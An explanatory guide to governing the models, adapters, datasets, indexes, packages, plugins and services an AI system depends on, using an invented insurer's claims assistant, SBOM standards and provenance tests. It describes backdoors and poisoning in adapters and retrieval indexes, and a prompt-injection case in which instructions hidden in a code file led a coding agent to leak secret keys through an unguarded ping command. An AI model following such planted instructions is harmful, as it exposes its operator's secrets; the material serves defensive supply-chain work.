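# Governing the models, datasets, plugins and services an AI system depends on

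## What it means to trust a dependency

Organisations that run AI systems build very little of them. A typical assistant runs on a language model from one company, loads software libraries that strangers maintain, searches a store of documents from several places and calls other companies' services over the internet. The organisation that runs the assistant (its operator) chooses and connects these parts, but the people who made them can keep changing them afterwards.

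A *dependency* is a model, adapter, dataset, index, package, plugin or external service that the system needs and that its operator did not make or does not fully control. Governing dependencies means deciding which ones to accept and on what evidence, who may change them, and how to remove one that goes wrong. Software engineers have faced these questions with ordinary code for decades. AI makes them harder because a model is a file of millions or billions of numbers (its *weights*), and a reviewer can learn far less about what a model will do by reading its weights than about what a program will do by reading its code.

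### Trusted and trustworthy

Security engineers call a part of a system *trusted* if it could break the system's safety or security by failing or behaving maliciously, whether or not it deserves to be relied on. A part is *trustworthy* if evidence supports the claim that it will behave as required. For example, a night guard is trusted as soon as he has keys to every room, but whether he is trustworthy depends on what his employer found out about him beforehand.

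The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022) defines trust as a belief that something will meet expectations, which people can hold with or without evidence, and trustworthiness as something a supplier or engineer has to demonstrate. For someone setting rules about dependencies, it is more useful to define trust as exposure. An operator who loses all faith in a supplier is still just as exposed to it, because losing faith does not remove the supplier's access.

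### The trusted computing base

The idea that every system has a definable set of trusted parts comes from US military computing. By the late 1960s people were sharing large computers remotely, and the Department of Defense wanted to know what had to work correctly to keep classified files from unauthorised users. A 1972 study for the Air Force by James P. Anderson's consultancy proposed a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt to access data against a list of what each user may do. Anderson required it to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

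*Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* (Nibaldi, 1979), a report for the research organisation MITRE, used the name *trusted computing base* for all of an operating system's access control mechanisms taken together. The idea was attractive because it reduced how much had to be proved. If the base contains every mechanism that matters to security, proving that the base works is enough to show that the rest of the system will comply with the *security policy*, the rules about what may and may not happen. The *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (Department of Defense, 1985), better known as the Orange Book, widened the term to cover all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce the policy.

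The Orange Book also warns that confidence in the trusted computing base falls as the amount of code in it grows. When designers add security to a finished system, the base spreads over most of that system, and testing becomes the only real evidence that it works. No test of something so complex is exhaustive, so the Department of Defense confined such systems to its lower ratings. An AI assistant that a company has assembled from bought parts would probably receive a low rating too.

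*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed how far the trusted set can extend beyond the parts anyone thinks to check. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a three-step attack through the compiler, the program that turns human-readable source code into a binary that machines run.

1. He alters the compiler so that it recognises the source of the Unix login program and builds a version that also accepts a password he knows. Anyone who reads the compiler's source would spot this.
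2. He adds a second alteration, which recognises the source of the compiler itself and puts both alterations back in.
3. He builds this altered compiler, installs the binary and deletes both alterations from the source. Every compiler that anyone builds from the clean source with that binary still carries them, and the login program stays open to him with no trace in any source file.

Thompson, who credited the idea to an Air Force critique of an earlier operating system, concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Nobody can follow that rule in practice, but one partial answer is to build the same source with a second, unrelated compiler and compare the results, a method that an annotated copy of Thompson's lecture traces to a later doctoral dissertation. Trusting a dependency also means trusting whatever shaped it, which for a model means its training data.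 Comparing results helps much less with models, because two training runs on the same data seldom produce identical weights.

### Seven kinds of dependency

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published the best-known official map of the AI supply chain in October 2025 and reissued it in March 2026 with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Britain, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore and South Korea. The Centre's list of changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), includes new advice to quarantine and test data before using it internally, and to test that models perform as expected. The joint guidance divides the supply chain into training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. The seven kinds of dependency fit into this scheme but divide it more finely where the operator of a language-model system has to make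 separate decisions.

Two of the kinds of dependency are data. A *dataset* is a collection of examples for training or testing a model, and anyone who slips altered examples into it can change the behaviour of every model that later trains on it. An *index* is a searchable store of passages, held as vectors. These are lists of numbers that an embedding model computes from text so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. The system finds the passages nearest to a question and gives the language model both the passages and the question. A few planted documents are enough to steer the answers, according to a survey of attacks by Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK*, and a planted passage can also contain an instruction that the model then follows.

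A *model* uses its weights to turn inputs into outputs. Someone who tampers with the weights can plant a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that causes abnormal behaviour while the model otherwise performs normally. Some model file formats can also carry ordinary malicious code, which runs when a program loads the file. An *adapter* is a small set of added weights that changes the behaviour of one particular base model. Most adapters are made with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), and *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports hundreds of thousands of them on public hubs such as Hugging Face. The paper also shows that poisoned training examples can reliably plant a backdoor in an adapter. A sound base model does not protect against this, and *LoRA-Patch* (2026) proposes a defence for the case where the base model is clean and frozen but the adapter is compromised.

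Software includes packages and any plugins that run on the operator's own machines. A *package* is a bundle of code that other programs load, and it normally runs with all the permissions of the program that loads it. The agencies report that in 2024, users of a compromised AI library unknowingly installed cryptocurrency-mining malware. A *plugin* is a tool, skill or tool server that a model can call, including the text that tells the model how to use it. Changing that text can change when the model calls the tool and what input it provides, even if the code stays the same.

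An *external service* runs on its supplier's computers and sends back answers. It can alter the system if its answers are wrong, late or missing, and its supplier sees everything the system sends. It belongs to the guidance's sixth part, third-party services, which also includes models and plugins that run on a supplier's machines.

The scheme has no separate category for infrastructure and hardware. The agencies advise organisations to treat them like any other technology, with signed drivers, verified start-up and separate networks for administration. An operator's existing IT rules should already cover these measures. The scheme helps least with adapters and plugins, which it does not cover separately. The agencies acknowledge that language models and agents may raise their own security concerns and refer readers to other sources for those.

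### Files the operator holds and services it calls

Some dependencies are files on the operator's own machines, and others are services that the operator sends requests to. The same model can be either, since a company can download open weights and run them itself or pay a provider to run them. This difference determines what the operator can check. A file stays the same until someone replaces it, and the operator can keep a copy, whereas a supplier can change a service overnight and the operator can judge it only by its replies.

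The basic tool for checking files is the *cryptographic hash*, a short string that a standard calculation produces from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters whether the file is a one-line setting or 20 gigabytes of weights. The same file always produces the same string, and changing even one character in the file produces a completely different one. Nobody has a practical way to make a second file that matches a given string. An operator can therefore record a file's hash when approving it and recalculate the hash before each use to check whether the file has changed.

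The Australian Cyber Security Centre cautions that a hash check only compares data with its source and does not account for changes made before publication. A model poisoned before its hash was published would therefore pass the check, as would the backdoored compiler Ken Thompson described. Digital signatures add evidence about who vouched for a file, but not about whether they were right to do so.

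An operator chooses its *direct* dependencies, but these bring *indirect* ones with them, such as the packages that a package loads, the data used to train an adapter, or the cloud company that rents machines to a model provider. Indirect dependencies usually outnumber direct ones, and the operator may not know they exist. Under the joint guidance, organisations should identify subcontractors as well as suppliers, and keep a bill of materials, which is a parts list for software and models.

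### If everything is trusted

By this definition, almost every part of an AI system is trusted, and no operator has the staff to examine hundreds of packages and several models in depth. If a rule requires this, many reviews will be recorded as complete without a thorough examination.

"Trusted" describes what a part can do, and the operator can change that. The Orange Book's principle of *least privilege* gives each user or program only the access its task requires. A part without the access to break a rule is outside the trusted set for that rule, however badly it behaves. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for running AI agents, applies this principle to suppliers by trusting each outside provider only as far as its declared role requires.

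Researchers from Google, Nvidia and five other institutions argue in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) that even the language model can be treated as untrusted. They do not assume that it is well behaved or hard to fool. Their trusted base consists of the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and a reference monitor that checks each action before it happens. Dehghantanha and Homayoun, by contrast, include the model's weights, its standing instructions and the pipeline that builds the index in the trusted base.

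The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because whether a model must be trusted depends on the rule being enforced. A few lines of ordinary code can enforce a payment limit whatever the model does, so the model doesn't need to be trusted to follow it. No such code exists for a rule that letters to customers must describe their insurance cover correctly, so the model has to be trusted unless a person reads the letters.

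A model that acts as a gate has to remain in the trusted base. *AgentKernel* (2026), another design for running agents, uses two classifiers built on language models to decide what content reaches an agent and which actions go ahead. The paper includes both in the trusted base and acknowledges that nobody has yet measured how well they withstand deliberate attack in that role. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that the classic theory assumed the trusted base would behave predictably, but nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy.

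A restriction on sending data out also has to cover every route. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running *ping*, a harmless-looking network test. Instructions hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and put them into the address it pinged. When that address was looked up, the keys were sent to the attacker.

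Each part that remains trusted gets a *consequence tier*, which ranks the harm it could do with the access it has and sets how much work it deserves. The idea has official precedents. NIST says any decision to trust should weigh the consequences of that trust proving misplaced, and the Orange Book requires stronger assurance as risk rises. Three tiers are enough for most operators. A part is *high* if it could cause serious harm before anyone stepped in, such as by moving money, exposing confidential records or disabling a safeguard. It is *medium* if the harm would be real but limited, and the operator could put it right. It is *low* if a failure would cause little more than inconvenience.

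A supplier's good reputation does not affect the tier. The tier determines how much evidence to ask for that a dependency is trustworthy, and reputation is weak evidence of that.

### The claims assistant

The example throughout is an invented insurer whose assistant handles household and travel claims. When a claim arrives, an address-checking service tidies up the postal address. A classifier then sends doubtful claims to a human claims handler and lets routine ones through. The classifier is an open-weight model (one that anyone may download) with an adapter that an outside firm trained on a dataset of past claims. The insurer holds copies of the model, the adapter and the dataset.

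For a routine claim, an embedding model finds relevant passages in an index of 4 million, drawn from policy wordings, court rulings and manufacturers' repair manuals. A gateway package sends the passages and the claim file to a hosted language model, which drafts a letter and, if the claim is valid, requests payment through a plugin on a payments company's server. Before the request leaves the insurer's systems, the insurer's own short program blocks any payment above £500 or to a bank account not already on the customer's policy.

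| Part | Kind | Held or called | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted language model | Model | Called | High | Its provider receives whole claim files, medical reports included, and nobody reads routine letters before they go out |
| Gateway package | Package | Held | High | It handles all of that text and holds the access key for the hosted model |
| Claims classifier | Model | Held | High | It determines which claims no person ever sees |
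| Classifier's adapter | Adapter | Held | High | It can change any of the classifier's decisions |
| Adapter's training data | Dataset | Held | High | Poisoned examples can reach live decisions through the adapter, and ordinary tests can miss a hidden trigger |
| Embedding model | Model | Held | Medium | Bad retrieval puts errors into letters, which the insurer can correct |
| Index of 4 million passages | Index | Held | Medium | A planted passage can mislead a customer about cover but cannot get past the payment limits |
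| Payments plugin | Plugin | Called | High | The company behind it can draw on the insurer's claims account |
| Address-checking service | External service | Called | Low | It receives an address without a name or claim number, and the customer confirms any correction |

Six of the nine dependencies are in the high tier, which is not surprising for a system that pays out money and reads medical reports. The insurer's short payment program already takes the hosted model out of the trusted set for the rule about payment limits, so the model stays high only because of the files it receives and the letters it writes. If the insurer stripped names and medical details from each file and had a handler read every letter, the model could drop to medium. The insurer would have to decide whether that is worth the handlers' time.

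The payment program does not stop the payments company from misusing its authority over the account, which it could do without any request from the assistant. The program also does not contain the gateway. Every package that the gateway loads has the gateway's access and so belongs in the same tier, including packages that the insurer never chose. Attackers have already compromised LiteLLM, a real package that does the same job as the gateway. Running the gateway in an isolated environment that can reach only the model provider would stop a bad release from sending claim files to an outside server, but the release could still read and alter everything that passes through the gateway.

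## What to record for each dependency

An operator can govern only the dependencies it knows about. The table for the claims assistant lists nine dependencies, on the assumption that somebody has found them all. In a real company, finding them takes some searching.

### Finding the dependencies

The easiest place to start is the *build manifest*, the file in which programmers list the packages their program needs. Packaging tools can expand it into a list of exact versions that also covers the packages those packages need. A manifest leaves out code copied from another project, and usually also leaves out models that the program downloads when it starts and services that it calls. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), advises recording copied code as a separate dependency. Scanning the finished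 program catches some of this code, because scanners can recognise known libraries from text and other traces inside the program.

Network logs show which outside computers the system contacts. At the insurer, they would reveal the address-checking service and the payments company's server, which may not be listed in any manifest. But they cover only the period when logging was on. If the insurer rebuilds its index twice a year, a month of logs may not show where the documents come from. The logs also identify a computer but not the model running on it.

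Gateway logs can record the model name in each request and the name the provider sent back. They miss requests that a team sends straight to a provider with its own key, and the provider's invoice may be the only record of those. Plugin settings list the tools a model may call, but not the services those tools call. Central settings also miss plugins that employees have installed on their own computers.

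An operator has to rely on the supplier's disclosures to know what a hosted service depends on. These disclosures contain only what the supplier knows and is willing to share, and they go out of date quickly. CISA acknowledges that hosted software changes so often that producing a new component list for every change could overwhelm both supplier and operator.

All five methods could miss the classifier's adapter if an engineer had copied it onto a server by hand, because it would not be listed in any manifest and would make no network connections. The insurer should also search its disks for model files, which are usually large and come in a few recognisable formats.

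### The G7 minimum elements

A *software bill of materials* (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. An *SBOM for AI*, which some authors call an AIBOM, extends the list to models, datasets and their properties. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which brings together the seven countries' cybersecurity agencies, worked with the European Commission to publish minimum elements for an SBOM for AI. These add to the minimum elements for all software, which CISA and 17 partner agencies revised that July.

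The G7 list is voluntary, but the law firm Morgan Lewis expects it to reach companies through contracts and customers' security questionnaires (*US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements*, 2026). The list also overlaps with the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires from providers of high-risk systems.

The list has 50 elements in seven clusters.

| Cluster | Elements | What they describe |
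|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The SBOM itself: who made it, when, with which tool and at what stage of the software's life |
| System level properties | 9 | The whole system: its components, its producer, how data moves through it and how it uses that data |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, origin, training, limits and licence |
| Datasets properties | 10 | Each dataset's identity, origin, contents, sensitivity and licence |
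| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software, and a link to a separate list of hardware |
| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certifications, the producer's security policy and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results, and operating figures such as uptime |

Seven of the model elements establish which model it is: name, identifier, version, timestamp, producer, hash value and hash algorithm. The identifier should be something that software can look up, such as a *package URL*, a standard form of address for a component in a public repository. A model may have several producers, because a company that fine-tuned it counts alongside the one that first trained it. (CISA's general rules allow only one producer per component.)

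The remaining six describe the model:

- **Description** covers its capabilities, known weaknesses and *lineage*, meaning the models it came from.
- **Properties** include its architecture and its number of parameters.
- **Input-output properties** include the kinds of data it handles and the longest text it can take in.
- **Training properties** cover every stage of training, usually through a link to documentation.
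- **Licence** should also specify whether the weights, architecture, data and training are open.
- **External references** link to model cards (the documentation pages that publishers write for their models), research papers and similar material.

A dataset's name, identifier and hash establish which dataset it is. The description gives its purpose, such as training or evaluation, and the content element gives its subject and format. Provenance covers the sources, the method of collection, the cleaning and labelling, the creator and, for synthetic data, the method of generation. Sensitivity records whether the data are personal, copyrighted, medical or financial. The other elements are statistical properties, licence, and dependencies, which cover the software that produced the dataset and any earlier dataset it was derived from. Provenance and sensitivity matter most for the claims classifier,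 because past claims contain medical details and whoever labelled them influenced which claims the classifier now lets through.

An SBOM author who has no access to a model's file should record the file's hash as unknown. The insurer would have to do this for its hosted language model, one of its most consequential dependencies. Under CISA's general rules, an author should also state whether a missing value is unknown or deliberately withheld. The provider knows the hash of its own weights, so its own SBOM would have to either give the hash or state that it is withheld. Even a published hash would be of limited use to the insurer, which cannot check it against the file the provider is running.

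The G7 group also considered an element for a system's autonomy, meaning how far it makes decisions by itself. Members thought this could help people judge how much damage a compromise would do, but they left it out, noting that jurisdictions may deal with autonomy differently, for instance through safety requirements. Leaving it out is reasonable for a list that suppliers fill in, because autonomy depends heavily on how the operator sets up the system. The operator should record it instead, since the hosted model's provider cannot know that the insurer lets the model request payments and send letters that nobody checks first.

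Adapters, indexes and plugins have no elements of their own. An author could list an adapter as a model and put its base model under lineage, an index as a database among the system's components, and a plugin as a software tool. Another author might reasonably classify them differently, which makes the results harder for software to compare.

### SPDX, CycloneDX and TAIBOM

The G7 list sets out what information to give but not how to encode it. Two file formats dominate, and CISA advises organisations to accept either.

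SPDX is a Linux Foundation format, and an earlier version of it is an international standard. Version 3.0, released in April 2024, added a set of fields for AI models and another for datasets. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2026) describes how a volunteer group with more than 90 participants chose the fields from 103 candidates. The model set has 20 fields, five of them required, and the dataset set has 18, six of them required. The group kept the required fields few because practitioners had objected to drafts that tried to capture everything, and most organisations did not hold such detailed information. For example, SPDX has a single field for documented biases rather than trying to list every kind.

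The group checked the fields against the registration duties in the EU AI Act and found that they could represent 13 of 14 pieces of information. It also interviewed ten practitioners without showing them the fields. The fields covered everything the practitioners asked for except configuration and deployment, which the group postponed to version 3.1. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) presents a test release with new sets of fields for services, operations, supply chains, safety and hardware. The SPDX project warned that some features might change before the final version.

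CycloneDX is an international standard from OWASP, a software security foundation. Its *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, treats a model as a kind of component and shows how to identify it precisely. In its example, the version of the Qwen-7B model is a *commit hash*, a code for one exact state of the repository, because models often lack ordinary version numbers. The example also lists Alibaba Cloud as the manufacturer and the Hugging Face hub as the supplier. Recording the manufacturer and supplier separately is sensible because a fault in training and a file swapped on the hub call for different responses.

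One repository can also contain several *quantised* copies of a model, which store each weight less precisely to save memory. The guide's example has four copies of Qwen3-8B, each with its own address. A record that gives only the repository's name doesn't identify which copy is running. CycloneDX can also record who contributed each piece of information and when, which helps when some entries come from a supplier and others from the operator's own tests.

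An operator can reasonably choose whichever format its existing tools produce. The third proposal, *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025), has a different aim. It describes a "Trusted AI Bill of Materials" in which each record is signed and links to the records before it. The records of the training data and training code lead to the record of the weights, and from there to the system in use. If a dataset turned out to be poisoned, an operator could follow the links to every model trained on it. The operator could trace a known fault in a training library the same way.

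Safronov and colleagues argue that SPDX and CycloneDX lack such links. They did not test this experimentally, and they treat SPDX as having no specific way to describe datasets, although version 3.0 has had one since 2024. They acknowledge that signatures in their own scheme, TAIBOM, are only as reliable as the people who sign, that there is no settled method for withdrawing a signature after a compromise, and that with petabytes of data it may be possible to sign only samples. They also caution that their use of "trusted" does not mean secure. TAIBOM could make it much harder to alter records unnoticed, but, like a hash check, it does not detect poisoning that happened before signing.

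### What a parts list leaves out

An SBOM describes what a component is and where it came from. Someone who has to approve a change, or switch a dependency off at night, also needs to know how the operator uses and controls it. The G7 list has no elements for most of this, so the operator should add eight fields:

- **Owner:** a named person at the operator who answers for the dependency, and a deputy.
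- **Permissions:** what it can read, change, spend or send, which keys it holds, and whether anyone checks its output.
- **Change channel:** the route by which a new version arrives, and everyone who can use it, including people at the supplier.
- **Approved version:** the version that someone accepted. An SBOM generated from the running system shows what is there, so comparing the two exposes unapproved changes.
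- **Evidence for approval:** the tests and documents behind the decision, with dates, and anything important that nobody tested.
- **Method of disablement:** the exact steps, who can carry them out, and what happens to the work in the meantime.
- **Tested substitute:** an alternative that the operator has actually tried, with the date, or "none".
- **Time needed to exit:** an estimate of how long it would take to stop relying on the supplier, and whether anyone has rehearsed it.

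The owner, the evidence and the time to exit take the same form for every kind of dependency. The other fields vary, as the table shows.

| Kind | Identity and approved version | Origin and contents | Permissions and change channel | Disablement and substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Held: repository, commit hash, exact file and its hash. Called: provider, full model name and settings, with the hash marked unknown | Producers, lineage, disclosed training data, known limits, licence | Text it receives, tools it can request, human checks; who can replace the file or change what the name points to | Earlier file to restore, or key to revoke; alternative tested on the same tasks |
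| Adapter | Hash of the adapter file, plus the repository, commit hash and file hash of its exact base model | Who trained it, on which version of which dataset, with what settings | Decisions it affects; who can deliver or load a new one | Whether the system can work without it; last good adapter |
| Dataset | Version, date and hash | Sources, collection, labelling, sensitivity, licence | Who can add, edit or relabel examples | Every model or adapter trained on it, since deleting the data does not undo the training |
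| Index | Version and build date; exact embedding model; splitting rules | Source snapshot: each document, its version and where it came from | Access rules for readers; who can add, alter or delete passages | How to remove one source; earlier copy to restore; time to rebuild |
| Package | Name, version, hash and registry, including indirect packages | Maintainers, source repository, licence | Files, keys and network addresses it can reach; who can publish releases; automatic updates | Earlier version to restore; alternative package or in-house code |
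| Plugin | Code version if available; saved copy of the text and input rules that the model sees | Developer, host, other services it calls | Actions, spending limits and credentials; who can change the code or the text | Remove it from the model's tools and revoke its credentials; manual procedure |
| External service | Address, interface version and contract | Supplier, subcontractors, where it processes data | Data sent and how long the supplier keeps them; notice it must give of changes | Key or connection to cut; second supplier or manual work |

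The adapter's row includes the exact base model because an adapter will usually load without an error on a different version with the same shape, and the combination may then behave in ways that nobody has tested. "Llama" or "Qwen" is too vague an entry. The entry also needs the model's precision, because a quantised copy may behave differently from the full-precision one used to train the adapter.

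An index has four entries of its own: the embedding model, the splitting rules, the source snapshot and the access rules. Vectors from different embedding models generally cannot be compared, so changing the model means recomputing the vectors for all 4 million passages. The splitting rules determine where one passage ends and the next begins. A bad split can separate a promise of cover from the exclusion that follows it, so that the language model receives only the promise. The source snapshot lets the insurer find every passage from a document that a manufacturer has since withdrawn. The access rules matter because copying a confidential document into an index can remove the restrictions that protected the original.

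Most operators should probably keep the governance fields in a separate record that uses the same identifiers as the SBOM. CycloneDX lets organisations add their own properties, so the fields could go in the SBOM itself, but operators may have to give that file to customers or regulators, who don't need to know which employee can revoke the payment key.

### How complete the records are

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, tested how much of this information a tool can collect from public model pages. They started with a snapshot of 2,942,466 models on the Hugging Face hub and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They then ran an OWASP tool that reads a model's page, writes a CycloneDX file and scores the file's completeness out of 100. The mean score was 54.31 and the highest was 68.7.

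Every file had a name, a version and a package URL, but the files were much less complete on what an approver would want to know. A licence appeared in 73% of them, training or related datasets in 39%, technical limitations in 17% and a safety risk assessment in 10%. Nearly all had a description, so almost every file would have passed a check that the field was filled, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

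Some of these gaps probably come from the tool. No file had an entry for intended use or training information, although many publishers discuss both in their model cards, which suggests that the tool failed to extract those fields. Erfan and colleagues accept that the tool's limits may have affected what appeared. The study is therefore good evidence of what automatic generation produces but weaker evidence of what publishers disclose. For a high-tier model, someone should read the model card itself.

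Other evidence points to poor documentation. The paper mentions that an earlier test of a different generator on 312 models also ran into incomplete metadata and inconsistent model cards. Rajbahadur and colleagues cite studies in which over 60% of models and 70% of datasets on Hugging Face lacked a complete card. They also report a trial at a large multinational software company between June and September 2024, in which automatic collection filled 40% of the SPDX fields for other companies' models. Somebody would have to research or request the rest, and some of it may not be available. Even ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two of the best-known image datasets, do not fully disclose their sources.

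A complete record can still be wrong. The OWASP score counts filled fields, so an incorrect licence earns as many points as a correct one. CISA acknowledges that a signature on an SBOM does not prove its contents are correct either. Checking a claim about a model's origin takes separate work.

### When the list becomes paperwork

One objection to lists this long is that people will fill them in, file them and never look at them again. Friedman and Leiserson (2026) raise a similar objection to the G7 elements in *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology. They argue that the list cannot serve as a minimum because none of its elements is mandatory. Some entries, such as "security controls", are so open-ended that two companies could give answers that no software could compare. They worry that uncertainty about what counts as an SBOM for AI will lead some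 companies to invest too little in transparency and others to collect data of little use.

Friedman and Leiserson still want SBOMs for AI. They propose that producers and customers agree on a shorter baseline, as the software industry did for ordinary SBOMs. The experience with SPDX supports them. A longer form would not have helped the start-up where one of the ten practitioners worked. The practitioner, an engineer, said that other work usually took priority over documentation there, and that they then spent a great deal of time explaining things anyway.

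The G7 group acknowledges that an SBOM for AI "by itself is not sufficient" for increasing security along the supply chain. It recommends connecting the SBOM to tools that scan for vulnerabilities and to published security warnings. When a warning about a package arrives, software can search every SBOM for that package within minutes. The search can miss an affected package if the SBOMs are incomplete, so CISA wants them to include indirect dependencies at every depth.

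Automatic matching covers known faults in named components, but it does much less for the governance fields, which go out of date whenever someone changes jobs or a supplier changes its terms. A reasonable rule is to keep a field only if somebody will use it to make a decision, and to record more fields for higher consequence tiers. The insurer's low-tier address-checking service needs little more than its identity, owner, permissions and how to disable it, while the high-tier parts need every field.

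The insurer can also test its records by having someone who did not write them pick a few dependencies at random twice a year and compare each record with the running system. That person could then ring the named owner and ask how to switch the dependency off, which would also show whether the record is out of date because the owner has left.

### Two records for the claims assistant

The table shows what the insurer might write for its hosted language model and for the classifier's adapter. All names, dates and figures are invented, and the hashes are shortened.

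| Field | Hosted language model | Classifier's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Kind and tier | Model, called, high | Adapter, held, high |
| Approved version | "Scribe-L 2026-09-15", approved 6 October 2026 | Version 3, approved 14 April 2026 |
| Hash (SHA-256) | Unknown to the insurer | 9f2c…e41b |
| Producer | The model provider | The outside firm that trained it; the base model's maker has a separate record |
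| Base model | Withheld by the provider | The classifier's open-weight model at commit a41d…, full-precision file, hash 03be…77c9 |
| Training data | Provider publishes a general summary and withholds its sources | 212,000 past claims from 2019 to 2024, hash 5d10…b2a8, labelled from handlers' decisions; contains medical details |
| Owner | Head of claims operations | Manager of the claims triage team |
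| Permissions | Reads whole claim files; writes letters that nobody reads before they go out; can request payments of up to £500 to accounts already on the policy | Can change any decision about which claims a handler sees; has no keys and no network access |
| Change channel | Provider can alter the service; four insurer engineers can change the model name in the gateway | Firm delivers a file; two insurer engineers can load it |
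| Evidence for approval | Handlers graded letters for 600 old claims; provider's security audit; no outside check of the weights | Results on 5,000 claims kept out of training; no test for hidden triggers |
| Method of disablement | Revoke the gateway's key; handlers write the letters | Send every claim to a handler; the base model cannot sort claims by itself |
| Tested substitute | None | Version 2, tested on the same 5,000 claims in April 2026 |
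| Time needed to exit | About ten weeks, not rehearsed | About four months to commission another adapter, not rehearsed |

The hosted model's record has more gaps, and the insurer cannot fill most of them. It cannot obtain the hash or make the provider name its sources. But it could test a second provider's model, and the word "none" in a high-tier record is a good reason to pay for that test.

The adapter's record looks better, but nobody checked for hidden triggers, a gap that the insurer could do more about. Version 2 may not be a safe substitute if the same firm trained it on much the same claims, because a poisoned example could have affected both versions. Version 2's record should therefore identify its dataset as exactly as the adapter's record does, so that the insurer can check for shared examples before it needs the substitute.

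## Establishing where models and datasets came from

Most of the information about origin in the insurer's two records is hearsay. The outside firm told the insurer how it trained the adapter, and the maker of the open-weight base model described that model on a public web page. Many models come with less information. Hugging Face lets publishers name a model's parent, but they can leave the field blank, and nobody verifies what they enter. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier survey in which more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face had no documented parent.

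To turn a claim into evidence, an operator should first make it specific enough to be proved wrong. "Built on a leading open model" is too vague to check. If the operator states that it fine-tuned a particular file, with a particular hash, on a particular dataset, the insurer can compare each detail with the copies it holds. The insurer can also ask for material that a truthful supplier would probably have kept, such as training settings, logs and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved partway through training). A supplier could forge these, but making them all agree takes work. Publishers can also sign statements about the datasets they used, as Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) propose in *Position*.

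A quick technical check is to compare the model's layout with that of its claimed parent, including the number and size of its layers. A mismatch needs explaining, but a match is only weak evidence that one model came from the other, because unrelated developers often copy a popular design.

### What passes from one model to another

A model's lineage can include several kinds of step, and each passes on different things.

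| Step | How it works | What it can carry forward |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | A developer trains an existing model further on new examples | Most of the parent's abilities, errors and biases, and any backdoor that the new training does not happen to remove |
| Merging | A developer combines the weights of several models, usually as a weighted average | Strengths and faults from every parent, and possibly every parent's licence terms |
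| Distillation | A developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" | The teacher's skills, style and mistakes, but none of its weights |
| Compression | A developer stores the weights less precisely (quantisation) or removes parts of the model (pruning) | Nearly everything in the original, although behaviour can shift enough that the original's test results no longer fully apply |

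A model can derive from several others in different ways. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made several small models by training other developers' models on the outputs of its own R1. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, got its starting weights from one of Alibaba's Qwen models and much of its later behaviour from R1. An operator who recorded only "Qwen" as its source would not know that a warning about R1 could apply to it.

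### Composer 2 and Kimi

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2. The announcement did not mention that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat, a developer worked this out within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a program on their own computer and reading the model's identifier in a request. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot employees who examined the model, though the two accounts could both be true.

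Cursor confirmed the connection within days. One of its vice-presidents said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind the finished product, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). The Decoder gives this as a quarter of the pretraining, which is a different quantity. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says the company continued training Kimi K2.5 on data that was mostly code. Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, and described the use as part of an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor also built the next version, Composer 2.5, on Kimi K2.5, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the additional training data as undisclosed.

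The evidence suggests that Cursor failed to disclose its use of Kimi K2.5 rather than stole the model, but the omission still mattered to customers. A company that had recorded Composer 2 as Cursor's own model would not have known that a fault in Kimi K2.5 might affect Composer 2, or that a rule about Chinese models might apply. The developer's method worked only because Cursor had left a recognisable name in the traffic. If Cursor had changed that name, customers would have had to infer the model's origin from its answers, which is much harder than comparing weights.

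### Tests that compare weights

Developers normally start training from random numbers. There is no reason to expect two models that began from different random numbers to have their internal units in the same order, but a fine-tuned model mostly keeps its parent's order.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) turned this into a statistical test in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. For each layer, the test pairs every unit in one model with a similar unit in the other. Units tend to pair with those in the same position if one model derives from the other, and pair at random if the models are independent. The test measures the rank correlation between the pairing and the original order, then combines the layers into a *p-value*, the probability that independent models would match at least this closely. The user can therefore set the false-alarm rate in advance.

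Among 21 models with the same design, the test identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. One of the models had received further training equal to more than a third of its parent's original training.

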